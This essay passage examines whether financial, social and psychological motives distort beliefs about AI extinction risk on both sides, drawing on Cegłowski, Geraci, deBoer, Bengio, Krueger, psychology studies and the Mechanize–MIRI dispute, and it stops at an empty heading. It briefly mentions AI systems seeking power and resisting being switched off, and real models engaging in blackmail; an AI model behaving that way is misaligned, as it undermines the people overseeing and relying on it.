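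Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is probably the best candidate for someone who profited from fear of AI. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. To a commenter on Lovely's article, Altman seemed to have used the danger to win support for OpenAI, then dropped it once ignoring safety became more profitable. Lovely largely agreed that some people may have exploited the fear, and thought OpenAI had gained the most from it. But he guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had recently convinced many people who had no financial stake in the idea.

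## Whether AI risk appeals because it offers meaning and status

Someone who makes no money from AI risk could still gain a sense of importance from it. The anonymous respondent of 2017 had this in mind when complaining of "hero-of-the-story biases". Maciej Cegłowski had made the same accusation at length a few months earlier, in a talk to web developers in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016).

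### Inside and outside arguments

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine that strangers in funny robes come to the door and say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. One response is to question them about their evidence, which he calls taking the inside view. Another is to take the outside view and look at the people instead of their arguments. They live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so they are probably a cult, even if an hour with them leaves you completely convinced.

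He distrusts good arguments partly because he learned that he was very easy to persuade. In his twenties he often drove home at night through the forests of Vermont, listening to a radio show about conspiracy theories, and sometimes he pulled over because he was sure a UFO was about to abduct him. He wonders whether something about very clever people makes them easy to convert to AI risk.

His inside arguments are about whether Bostrom's scenario could happen. He argues that a machine much cleverer than us might not be able to make us do what it wants, just as Stephen Hawking couldn't have persuaded an unwilling cat to get into a carrier. He also argues that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a machine that loved paper clips might write poems about them instead of turning everyone into paper clips.

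The outside arguments concern how the belief affects the people who hold it. Cegłowski thinks it makes them grandiose. Bostrom compared all the happiness in one future life to a teardrop of joy, and calculated that the teardrops at stake could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Cegłowski says this is a heavy burden to put on a twenty-year-old developer, and that malaria and war hardly seem worth anyone's time in comparison.

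He also calls the belief a religion in disguise. Atheists can imagine building an all-powerful being, which will be kind if they program it correctly and the Devil if they don't. He says the belief promises them eternal life and gives them a reason to act immediately, and adds, "And of course, they need money!" He calls the resulting outlook comic-book ethics, in which a few lone heroes save the universe by clever thinking. He says the industry is full of rich men who think they are Batman, and that none of them wants to be Robin. He also thinks enthusiasts give each other credit for outlandish ideas because they see following an argument to its conclusion as courageous.

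This last accusation is the most useful because it explains how a group could drift towards extreme beliefs even if its members weren't especially vain. If boldness earns respect, someone who thinks the danger is moderate has little to gain by saying so. The other accusations mostly show that the belief may be bad for the people who hold it. That might be a reason to keep them out of positions of power, but it doesn't affect what a machine would do.

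MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) begins with the broader implications of the talk, then answers the inside arguments in detail, and ends with the nature of the debate. A story from the start of Cegłowski's talk suggests that the inside arguments do need an answer, regardless of how the people making them look. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. From the outside, this small group of brilliant men would have looked grandiose for thinking the world might depend on their calculations. But Cegłowski calls their concern legitimate, and they settled it by doing the calculations. He points out that they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, while nobody understands minds. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but it also means that nobody can calculate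 a margin of safety for AI.

### Technical claims that time has overtaken

Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it was fun to think about and "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". The claim about experiment was roughly true in 2016, but researchers can now test working systems for dangerous behaviour.

He also said that an AI would start out on a server without any agency and would have to talk people into doing things for it. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a 2026 feature in the University of Pennsylvania student magazine *34th Street Magazine*, mentions programs such as Claude Code that run commands on a user's computer, send emails and build entire apps. He expected the first AI to develop at human speed, perhaps with decades of babysitting, because it would have only people to learn from. But language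 models learn within months from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Some of his claims have held up better. He was largely right that progress was coming from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, and that these networks were hard to understand after training. But a machine that nobody understands is harder to check for dangerous aims. He also argued that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of programming a superintelligence with perfect values. He meant this as an objection to Bostrom, but anyone who accepts it has more reason to worry about AI.

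The arrival of experiments also affects his charge about outlandish ideas. When nobody can test ideas, people can earn a reputation only by how they reason, and boldness is easy to admire. Experiments can show publicly that someone's idea is wrong.

Matias (2026) argues in *Strange Stability* that governments have so rarely used nuclear weapons that policymakers had to rely on speculative forecasts, which made physicists and other scientists unusually influential. Matias thinks that arguments over the science of AI are likewise fights over "who will get money and influence". That may be true, but the physicists also had something to gain from people's fear of nuclear war, and people were still right to be afraid because the weapons could destroy a city.

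### Salvation stories and research money

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied the link between AI and religion in more detail than Cegłowski did. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) examines popular science books in which the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others predicted that machines would soon become vastly more intelligent than people, and that people would escape death by copying their minds into machines.

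Geraci argues that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In the ancient version, good people suffer in an evil world until God sets up a new kingdom and gives them glorious new bodies to live in forever. In the modern version, minds suffer because brains learn slowly and die, until technology produces a new world of computation and gives them machine bodies. Most of these writers rejected God, but Geraci thinks their themes of salvation gave their books "cultural authority".

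Geraci also argues, in his book of the same year, *Apocalyptic AI*, that these ideas encourage public and private funding for robotics and AI. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of nanotechnology, and Geraci says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on it. Kurzweil also founded Singularity University on a NASA site in California with money from Google and several entrepreneurs. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

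Kurzweil was only one advocate of nanotechnology, so it's hard to say how much of Congress's spending on it was due to him. Geraci also reports evidence that researchers in the field were less impressed. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed these claims before. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for professional engineers, published a special report on the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours. Most of its contributors thought this was far off or impossible.

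Geraci was studying people's hopes for technology, which is a more basic problem for critics of AI risk. A roboticist who warns that robots may kill everybody gives people a reason to stop paying for robots, unlike one who promises that robots will make us immortal. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) also begins with a dream of technology that extends life and frees the mind from the body. So the comparison with religion explains enthusiasm for building AI better than it explains fear of it.

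However, many people have felt both hope and despair about AI. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, note that many people now interpret advances in AI with human extinction in mind, and cite Beth Singler's argument that anxiety lies behind both feelings. Bostrom warned that AI might destroy us, but he also wrote about a future with oceans of joyful tears. But wishful thinking would tempt someone with both views to ignore the danger, because it stands between them and the paradise they hope for.

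Even a close resemblance to religion wouldn't show that AI risk is false, just as a belief's origin doesn't show whether it is true (to assume otherwise is the genetic fallacy). Several of the features that Cegłowski lists also aren't unique to religion. People who warn about a pandemic say that everyone must act now, that many lives are at stake and that they need money. AI risk also differs from the Christian story, in which the faithful are saved, because a machine that wiped out humanity would kill the people who had predicted it too.

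Geraci's comparison with Japan suggests a more modest worry. Robots fit easily into Buddhist and Shinto traditions there, and Shinto priests often performed rituals when Japanese factories first introduced robots. If culture affects how people imagine robots, Westerners may find an AI apocalypse plausible partly because they already know the story. That is a reason to check the argument for AI risk step by step, which will also show whether it depends on that story.

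### Living at the decisive moment in history

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer says he thinks people exaggerate AI because they want to live in important times. He blames widespread dissatisfaction with modern life and a natural tendency to assume that our own time matters most because we are in it. He compares believers in AI to the Jacobins, who expected a republic of perfect virtue, and to the Xhosa in southern Africa, who caused a famine by slaughtering their cattle after a teenage girl prophesied that this would drive out the British.

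In another post he turned this into an argument from probability. Suppose that our species lasts 300,000 years and you live for 100. Your life covers a tiny fraction of human history, so the most important period is very unlikely to fall within it. (deBoer gave the fraction as 0.33 percent, but it is 0.033 percent.)

Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replies that this works only for events that are equally likely in any century. Nuclear weapons were never going to appear in 184,500 BC. He distinguishes three ways in which an event could be spread across history, each of which gives a different chance that it falls within your lifetime:

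| The event is equally likely in every... | Example | Chance that it falls within your lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| year | The biggest asteroid strike in human history | 0.03% |
| human life | The birth of the greatest playwright | about 7% |
| step of technological and economic progress | The most important invention so far | about 15% |

The second figure is the share of all people who have ever lived who are alive now, about 7 percent. The third, 15 percent, is Alexander's guess at the share of all technological progress that has happened since deBoer was born, based on measures such as the growth of the world economy. He defines the singularity as an economic change as big as the invention of farming or the Industrial Revolution. There have been two such changes, so he doubles the 15 percent and puts the chance of another in our lifetimes at about 30 percent.

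These numbers are very rough. Alexander estimated some of them from a graph, and he admits he doesn't know how to calculate the chance of an apocalypse. If the world ended tomorrow, 7 percent of all humans who have ever lived would have been alive to see it, but that isn't the chance that it will end. Still, he only needs to show that the starting probability, before any evidence, isn't absurdly small, and he does. He adds that evidence can quickly overwhelm a starting probability. Only 0.05 percent of people are born in Los Angeles, but a person who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should be almost certain that they were.

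This answers deBoer's argument from probability but not his psychological one, because people could believe out of vanity that our time is unusually important even if that is true. But deBoer also says that everyone has this tendency and that he has to resist it himself, so it can't explain why Alexander believes in a coming transformation and deBoer doesn't. Dissatisfaction with modern life does vary between people, but it would make them long for any great change, and most would presumably prefer a good one.

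deBoer's list of failed prophecies has a gap too. It's fair to point out that promises of paradise have always failed. But a correct prediction of human extinction could never appear on such a list, because nobody would be left to write it down.

### Who believes that the world will end?

Psychologists have recently begun to measure beliefs like these. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people and then surveyed 1,409 American adults. Nearly a third of the Americans expected the world to end within their lifetime. So anyone who warns of an apocalypse has a large audience that already expects one, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

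The questionnaire covers how soon people think the end will come, whether humans or a divine power will cause it, how much influence they personally have over it, and whether it will be good or bad. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that each participant also read about one kind of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI. Those who felt the end was near thought the risks were more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures such as martial law. This remained true when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and belief in conspiracies.

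The survey can't show whether a general feeling of doom came before people's fear of AI, though a critic could reasonably conclude that the doom makes them more afraid. Someone who has read a lot about nuclear weapons or AI might instead expect the end soon because of what they read. As Billet says in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, these beliefs have consequences whether or not they are accurate.

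This research gives little support to Cegłowski's claim that atheists find a substitute religion in AI. Nonreligious participants thought the end was further off than religious participants did, and they didn't look forward to it. If people without a religion generally craved an apocalypse to replace the religious one, we would expect the opposite. These findings are averages, though, and a few thousand programmers could be different.

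Billet's research is more relevant to the hero motive. He told the German broadcaster DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards. Having a role may therefore make a frightening belief easier to live with. That could help to explain why people keep working on AI risk for years, but not why they first believed in it. It also doesn't fit pessimists such as Yudkowsky well, since they expect no utopia.

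### Do people predict that AI will arrive in time to save them?

One suspicion about wishful thinking can be tested. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, and it goes back to Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She reportedly found that the dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

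Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked whether the same was true of human-level AI. They could estimate the predictor's year of death for 55 of the 95 predictions in their collection, which went back to 1950. If the law held, most of the predicted dates should have been close to that year, but only 12 of the 55, or 22 percent, were within five years of it. As a rough comparison, if the dates had been scattered evenly over the thirty years before and after death, about 17 percent would have fallen in that range by chance.

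Perhaps people only want AI to arrive at some point before they die. In Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions*, a post about an earlier version of the analysis, Sotala assumed that everyone lives to 80 and counted only each person's first prediction. Nineteen of the 46 people expected AI within their lifetime.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* also compares people's ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If people expected AI at the end of their lives, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a 70-year-old about ten, so age and waiting time would be strongly correlated. The actual correlation was close to zero (−0.017).

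These results make it unlikely that a wish to escape death had much effect on when people expected human-level AI. They don't rule out the pattern that Maes reported, since copying a mind would be a much more direct way to escape death than human-level AI would. They also cover only predictions of when AI will arrive, not of whether it will be dangerous. But they remove one of the more popular reasons for calling belief in AI a "rapture of the nerds".

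Armstrong and Sotala found what they called weak evidence that people predict AI will arrive soon enough for their own work to seem important, but late enough that they may have retired before anyone can prove them wrong. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) corrected this part of their analysis after finding that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet.

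Once Armstrong had grouped the predictors properly, 54 percent of predictions from researchers who specialised in human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 percent from other AI researchers. The specialists may have wanted their work to matter soon, but people who already expected human-level AI soon were also more likely to specialise in it.

Warnings about AI now often cover a much shorter period. Coxon said that AI could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. If nothing like that happens, he will still be in mid-career when people ask him about his warning.

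### Ridicule, dread and prestige

Before about 2023, people who believed in AI risk were often ridiculed. Cegłowski, for example, warned his audience against becoming an "AI weenie" and called the self-professed rationalists the craziest people in his industry. Believing in AI risk therefore seems to have been a poor choice for anyone who wanted to be admired.

However, the ridicule was uneven. Cegłowski himself said that Hawking, Musk and many Silicon Valley investors and billionaires found the argument persuasive. A programmer who agreed in 2016 might have lost the respect of some colleagues and gained the respect of others. Yudkowsky had far fewer people to impress when he was working on the problem in 2005. The ridicule is therefore good evidence that the earliest believers weren't seeking prestige, but weaker evidence about people who joined once they could find friends who agreed with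 them.

A belief that causes dread is also an odd thing to wish for. Hazem Hassan, who runs the effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, told 34th Street Magazine that AI risk had made him less excited about the far future. He compared the belief to thinking that everybody has cancer when nobody around you agrees, and said he would gladly be mocked later for exaggerating if it meant people were still alive. In Kunda's caffeine experiment, the women with the most to fear from the article found it less convincing. If people usually resist frightening news, a wish for meaning would have to be strong enough to overcome that resistance.

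AI risk may appeal to some people because it offers meaning and status, even if it also frightens them. Cegłowski kept listening to a radio show that terrified him, although it offered him no role in saving the world.

In 2022 a summer programme called the Atlas Fellowship chose 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants. Funders close to effective altruism paid for scholarships of up to $50,000, and the programme brought the students to Berkeley for lectures on the danger from AI. Evan Osgood, one of the fellows in the magazine's feature, learned that there were only around 100 AI safety researchers in the world and remarked that they could probably all fit in the house where he was staying. An ambitious seventeen-year-old might enjoy the thought of joining such a small group. Another fellow, Samuel Ratnam, said that the worksheets at a similar programme felt as if they "indoctrinate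 you into an ideology".

This is the best evidence that meaning and status attract people to AI risk, although it comes from a handful of students at a few programmes. The students received praise, friends and money while they were still deciding what to believe. But Crystal Lin, who helped run a similar club in Toronto, resigned because she disliked feeling "instrumental".

Adults can now gain prestige from the subject too. *The Problem*, which sets out MIRI's position, mentions a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" and a report commissioned by the State Department that warned of an "extinction-level threat". Soares's book with Yudkowsky became a *New York Times* bestseller, and the Carnegie Endowment, a prominent foreign policy institute, made him the first guest on its relaunched podcast, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025). Andrew Ng suspects that some people raise the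 alarm to play the saviour, and anyone who does so now has a much bigger audience.

As a result, starting to worry about AI in 2026 is weaker evidence of sincerity than starting in 2005. But the new popularity removes part of the appeal that Cegłowski described, because a person can't belong to a tiny group of heroes who saw the danger if senators and bestseller readers see it too. People who joined for that feeling should have begun to lose interest. Soares hasn't, though fame may have made up for the loss. But fame can't explain why he believed in the danger in 2014, when he left Google for a small, little-known nonprofit.

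## Motives for dismissing AI risk

People who dismiss AI risk have salaries, reputations and feelings to protect too. Some earn their living from AI or have spent their careers building it. Others don't want to be laughed at, would rather not think about extinction, or dislike what governments would have to do if the danger were real.

### Pride and dread

Yoshua Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), describes some of his own motives for dismissing AI risk. He began his research in 1986, and for most of his career he didn't think about how anyone might misuse it, because AI seemed so far from human abilities. He read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and understood its argument that people might lose control of a very capable machine, but he didn't fully take in what this meant for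 his own career. He continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

He also dismissed the risk because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and probably so unlike existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for failures and found some. But within a month or two it had impressed him, and he had already spent over two years on a method that might supply some of the reasoning ability it lacked. He now thought, with 90 percent confidence, that human-level AI would take 5 to 20 years, and he signed an open letter asking for more caution.

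Bengio says changing his mind about AI risk was hard because it meant questioning the value of his own work. Most people want to see themselves as good, he writes, and it hurts to think that they may have contributed to something very destructive, so they dismiss the thought or look for reassuring arguments. He also describes dread, saying that he has a young grandchild and that some days he wishes he could stop thinking about what might happen.

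Few scientists describe their own biases so openly, but his account is from memory, and someone who has just changed his mind may be too hard on his former self. His belief about timing can explain most of what he did. If human-level AI had been a century away, he could reasonably have read Russell's book and gone back to work. He also changed his mind within months once the evidence improved, which fits Kunda's view that people can't believe whatever they want. Pride and dread may better explain why he didn't ask how sure he was about the timing after reading the book.

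Bengio asks people on both sides, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He doesn't use his story to attribute motives to the researchers who disagree with him.

### Fear of looking foolish

Embarrassment could also keep people from taking AI risk seriously. *Facing ai extinction*, David Krueger's April 2023 comment piece for New Scientist, begins with a White House press conference where the press secretary couldn't help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill literally everyone on Earth.

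Before 2012, the AI researcher Krueger knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being switched off, but he assumed that experts had good reasons not to worry about it. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and were working on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders began to worry about human-level AI again, researchers quickly called them ignorant and dismissed their worries as science fiction.

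People can dismiss AI risk without having a salary to protect. A student who joined the field in 2010 could have learned from respected colleagues that serious people didn't discuss it, much as G. A. Cohen's generation at Oxford learned to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction. Colleagues' attitudes can lead someone to a mistaken belief, as financial self-interest can.

It's also a more forgiving explanation, because the skepticism was partly based on evidence. Earlier researchers had promised human-level AI and failed to deliver it, so their successors had grounds to distrust the next promise. But those failures only supported doubts about when such a machine would arrive, and gave no reason to think it would be safe.

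Krueger adds that AI researchers are often ignorant of the arguments for AI risk. A survey can check this claim, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports one. He also says that many people dismiss the worry because no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system will kill everyone.

Scientists are right to avoid claims they can't support, but the habit can mislead them when they have to decide what to do. Bengio recalls that in 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed about how to treat the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi put the chance at 10 percent and thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. A researcher with Fermi's instincts could dismiss AI risk out of professional caution, without wanting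 it to be false.

Russell was less forgiving than Krueger in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), which comes from a chapter of *Human Compatible*. With so much at stake, he wrote, one would expect the best minds to be weighing the risks and looking for solutions. As far as he knew, they weren't, and a great deal of effort had gone into "various forms of denial" instead. He had collected dozens of arguments against worrying, and thought that those of some well-known AI researchers hardly deserved a reply.

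A bad argument from a clever person suggests that they weren't trying very hard, but the reason is unclear. They may have found the conclusion painful, or they may never have given the question much thought, as Krueger supposes. Russell also comes close to treating disagreement itself as a sign of bias, which Ballantyne warns against.

Some sceptics have better arguments. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, including unstated ones. In one of the interviews, Yann LeCun argued that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that it will block such attempts the way a filter blocks spam. He added that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and that breakthroughs in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive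 lead.

Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that permanent control of a superhuman machine is impossible. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues do not say why anyone holds these views. But nobody can yet check how well people would recover from losing control of a superhuman machine, so a motive could affect either man's answer without his noticing.

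### Dislike of the remedy

Someone may also deny a problem because they dislike the solution. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this idea in four studies.

In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats in the United States read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy to address the problem. Some read about a carbon tax or another form of regulation, while others read about a free-market solution such as new green technology. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22 percent of Republicans who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55 percent of those who read about the free-market solution. The policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

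Both versions gave the same forecast, and a carbon tax isn't evidence about the climate. Campbell and Kay found a similar effect on the left. People who favoured gun control played down how common violent break-ins were when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

The size of the effect is less certain. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, from both parties, so the figures of 22 and 55 percent probably come from no more than a few dozen Republicans each. Graham Dixon of Ohio State University and his co-authors later offered some support for the effect, arguing that pointing to free-market solutions makes conservatives more accepting of climate change.

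However, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Campbell and Kay both took part in the research. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and they worked about equally well on both parties. These attitudes aren't estimates of future temperatures, so the finding doesn't directly contradict the 2014 result, but it makes the 33-point gap look much too large to expect outside that experiment.

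Solution aversion probably matters more for AI now than it did in 2015. Few people in technology would object to more technical research, but many dislike the treaties and bans that those worried about AI risk now ask for. An engineer who distrusts governments therefore has a new reason to hope the danger isn't real, even if the danger hasn't changed. The same proposals also give people who already wanted to rein in technology companies a new reason to believe the danger is real.

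Sceptics tend to oppose regulation, but that alone does not show solution aversion, because anyone who sincerely thinks the danger is small will see little need for new laws. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) had the same problem in interpreting views on climate change. They found that people who believed in it more strongly also supported climate policies more, but acknowledged that opposition to the policies might be lowering belief, rather than the reverse. Researchers could test for solution aversion by repeating Campbell and Kay's experiment with AI. All participants would read the same evidence of danger, then some would read about a ban and others about a research programme, and all would estimate the risk.

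### Does money change what people believe?

Critics of AI companies often assume that employees play down the danger because their income depends on doing so. *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) tested a similar idea about climate change with 4,000 American adults. The journal accepted the researchers' plan before they collected any data, so they couldn't adjust their predictions to fit the results.

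In an experiment by Stoetzer and Zimmermann, some participants could keep $20 that would otherwise go to fighting climate change. A control group could only choose how to divide $20 between two climate charities. The researchers then surprised both groups by asking them to guess how many out of 100 climate scientists doubted that humans were the main cause of global warming. Participants could earn money for an accurate guess. Stoetzer and Zimmermann expected higher guesses from the group that could keep the $20, since widespread doubt among scientists would be a good excuse for taking it.

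About 41 percent did take it. But the average guess was 33 scientists in the group that could keep the money and 36 in the control group. This difference is the opposite of the prediction and could easily be due to chance. Two further groups chose between an accurate video and one that played down climate change. About half picked the misleading video, whether or not they had been able to keep the money.

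The experimenters randomly assigned who had the opportunity to take the money, and this made no difference to how often people chose the misleading video. Those who took the money did choose it more often, but this is more likely because people who cared less about the climate were more willing to do both than because greed made them want an excuse.

A critic could make the same mistake about AI companies, because people who were never worried are also more likely to work there.

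The experiment is a limited guide to how careers affect beliefs. Twenty dollars is far less than the value of a job or a large stake in a company, and people made their guesses shortly after the choice, without years of practice at justifying it. They were also guessing what scientists thought, not how bad climate change would be. A large salary may still bias people, but the experiment gives a reason to ask for evidence of that bias rather than assume it.

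### *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

Financial motives were the main issue in a dispute that began in November 2025. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares call for a ban on building superhuman AI. Barnett and his co-authors run Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work in the economy.

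Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and analogies and gives almost no evidence from real AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which produced desires that nobody could easily have predicted, such as a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only change genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, whereas training directly adjusts all the connections in a network. They think this makes the result of training much easier to predict.

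Yudkowsky and Soares list some worrying behaviour by real systems, including blackmail and antisemitism. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien. They add that companies have made language models far more obedient by fixing problems they noticed after release. They also argue that if Yudkowsky and Soares can explain a friendly machine as easily as a hostile one, no evidence could ever prove their theory wrong.

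After someone reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Nick Laing wrote that its arguments were reasonable but hard to read in good faith because the company was in the business of speeding up AI. Laing would have taken them more seriously from philosophers or from AI researchers who weren't running such a company.

Another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, replied that the same logic applied to MIRI. It paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and donors would probably stop giving if they announced that AI was safe. Bouchard thought MIRI's motive might be stronger, because the founders of Mechanize had skills they could use in safety work, while Yudkowsky and Soares had few other options.

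A former MIRI intern disagreed. MIRI's salaries weren't high for the industry, since OpenAI offered researchers on one of its safety teams $310,000 to $460,000 to start with, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. Another reader pointed out that Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could go back to such work. The former intern also wrote that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded.

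Barnett agreed that money was a more plausible explanation for his own views than for Yudkowsky's, because he stood to gain far more. But he said he had been arguing publicly against AI risk and against a pause since at least 2023, and had no plans to start a company until shortly before he did. If he had wanted only to get rich, he could have kept quiet, or founded a company that called itself safe while making AI more capable. He thinks people's friends and colleagues influence their views much more than money does.

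Yudkowsky also replied that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he realised that making AI safe might be a problem in itself, and told the main donor, who had been paying him to build AI as fast as possible. In the early 2020s he announced that technical safety research wouldn't be finished in time. MIRI kept going both times, so he didn't expect to lose his job if he changed his mind again. He had also received a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his salary, partly so that he could afford to change his mind.

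The order of events counts in Barnett's favour, as it did in Amodei's, though owning the company could still make it harder for him to give up his scepticism. One reader also noted that Barnett's reply mostly answered a charge of lying, and that people may sacrifice a lot to keep believing they are doing the right thing.

The same applies to Yudkowsky. His two changes of mind are good evidence that he can disappoint a donor, but both made the problem look more serious. Announcing that AI was safe would be a harder test of whether MIRI's supporters would stay.

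The arguments about evolution and training had received very little attention. Bouchard complained that only one comment so far had dealt with the substance of the essay.

### Do the two sides cancel out?

The earlier calculation about biased endorsements can cover two camps if we ask one person from each. Whatever the evidence, a share *m* of the worried camp says that AI is dangerous, and a share *d* of the sceptical camp says that it isn't. Everyone else responds to evidence with the same invented probabilities as before, 0.8 and 0.2.

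The worried person says that AI is dangerous. If *m* is 0.5, that endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as before. The sceptic says that AI is safe, and the ratio for this dismissal is:

[*d* + 0.2(1 − *d*)] / [*d* + 0.8(1 − *d*)]

If *d* is also 0.5, this comes to 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. If the two people judged independently, you can multiply the ratios, 1.5 and 0.67, to get 1, which leaves your original estimate unchanged. The table shows the results when one camp is more biased, again starting from 50 percent.

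| Biased share of worried camp (*m*) | Biased share of sceptical camp (*d*) | Ratio for the endorsement | Ratio for the dismissal | Combined ratio | Your new probability that AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 1.41 | about 58% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.67 | 0.71 | about 42% |

The two statements cancel out whenever the camps are equally biased, even if both are 90 percent biased. So when someone defending concern about AI risk shows that sceptics have motives too, this offsets the charge of bias only if the motives are about equally strong. The same is true for a sceptic who points to MIRI's salaries.

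A statement against interest keeps its full weight as evidence, so a warning from a sceptic of AI risk has a ratio of 4. Bengio's change of mind in 2023 was therefore better evidence than another warning from MIRI would have been.

It's hard to say whether people who worry about AI risk are more biased than those who dismiss it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader used motivated reasoning to explain why AI experts rated the danger higher than superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events. Another commenter replied that AI developers could just as easily gain from playing the danger down, since that protects their profits and makes them look like creators of a wonderful technology. The commenter added that one could replace AI with nuclear war or climate change without changing the rest of the argument, and thought that an explanation so easy to change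 isn't a good one without further evidence.

If a motive would make people equally likely to exaggerate a danger and to deny it, knowing that someone has the motive is no evidence of which they have done. For example, a shareholder in an AI company has a financial reason to want AI to be extremely powerful, which is one of the premises of AI risk, and also to want it to be easy to control. A critic can cite the first wish to accuse the shareholder of exaggerating the risk, or the second to accuse them of denying it. An explanation based on motives is useful only if it predicts who will believe what, for instance that people will worry less after they receive shares.

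A commenter in another discussion, who had researched cognitive biases for years, concluded that motivated reasoning, on average, pushes people harder towards dismissing AI risk than towards exaggerating it. The commenter acknowledged that worried people might exaggerate out of loyalty to their group, a wish to be proved right, or fear of change. But most of the worried people the commenter had in mind loved technology. They expected safe AI to cure diseases and perhaps save their families from dying, and they would have been delighted to find a good argument for building it, a temptation the commenter also felt.

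This is plausible for someone who works on AI and hopes to benefit from it. It also fits Bengio's account of how much he would like to stop worrying. But the commenter was worried about AI risk and was judging the strength of their own biases, which people do badly. It is also less plausible for someone who has spent ten years at an organisation that campaigns against AI, and whose friendships and income now depend on being worried.

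### Why believers argue more than sceptics

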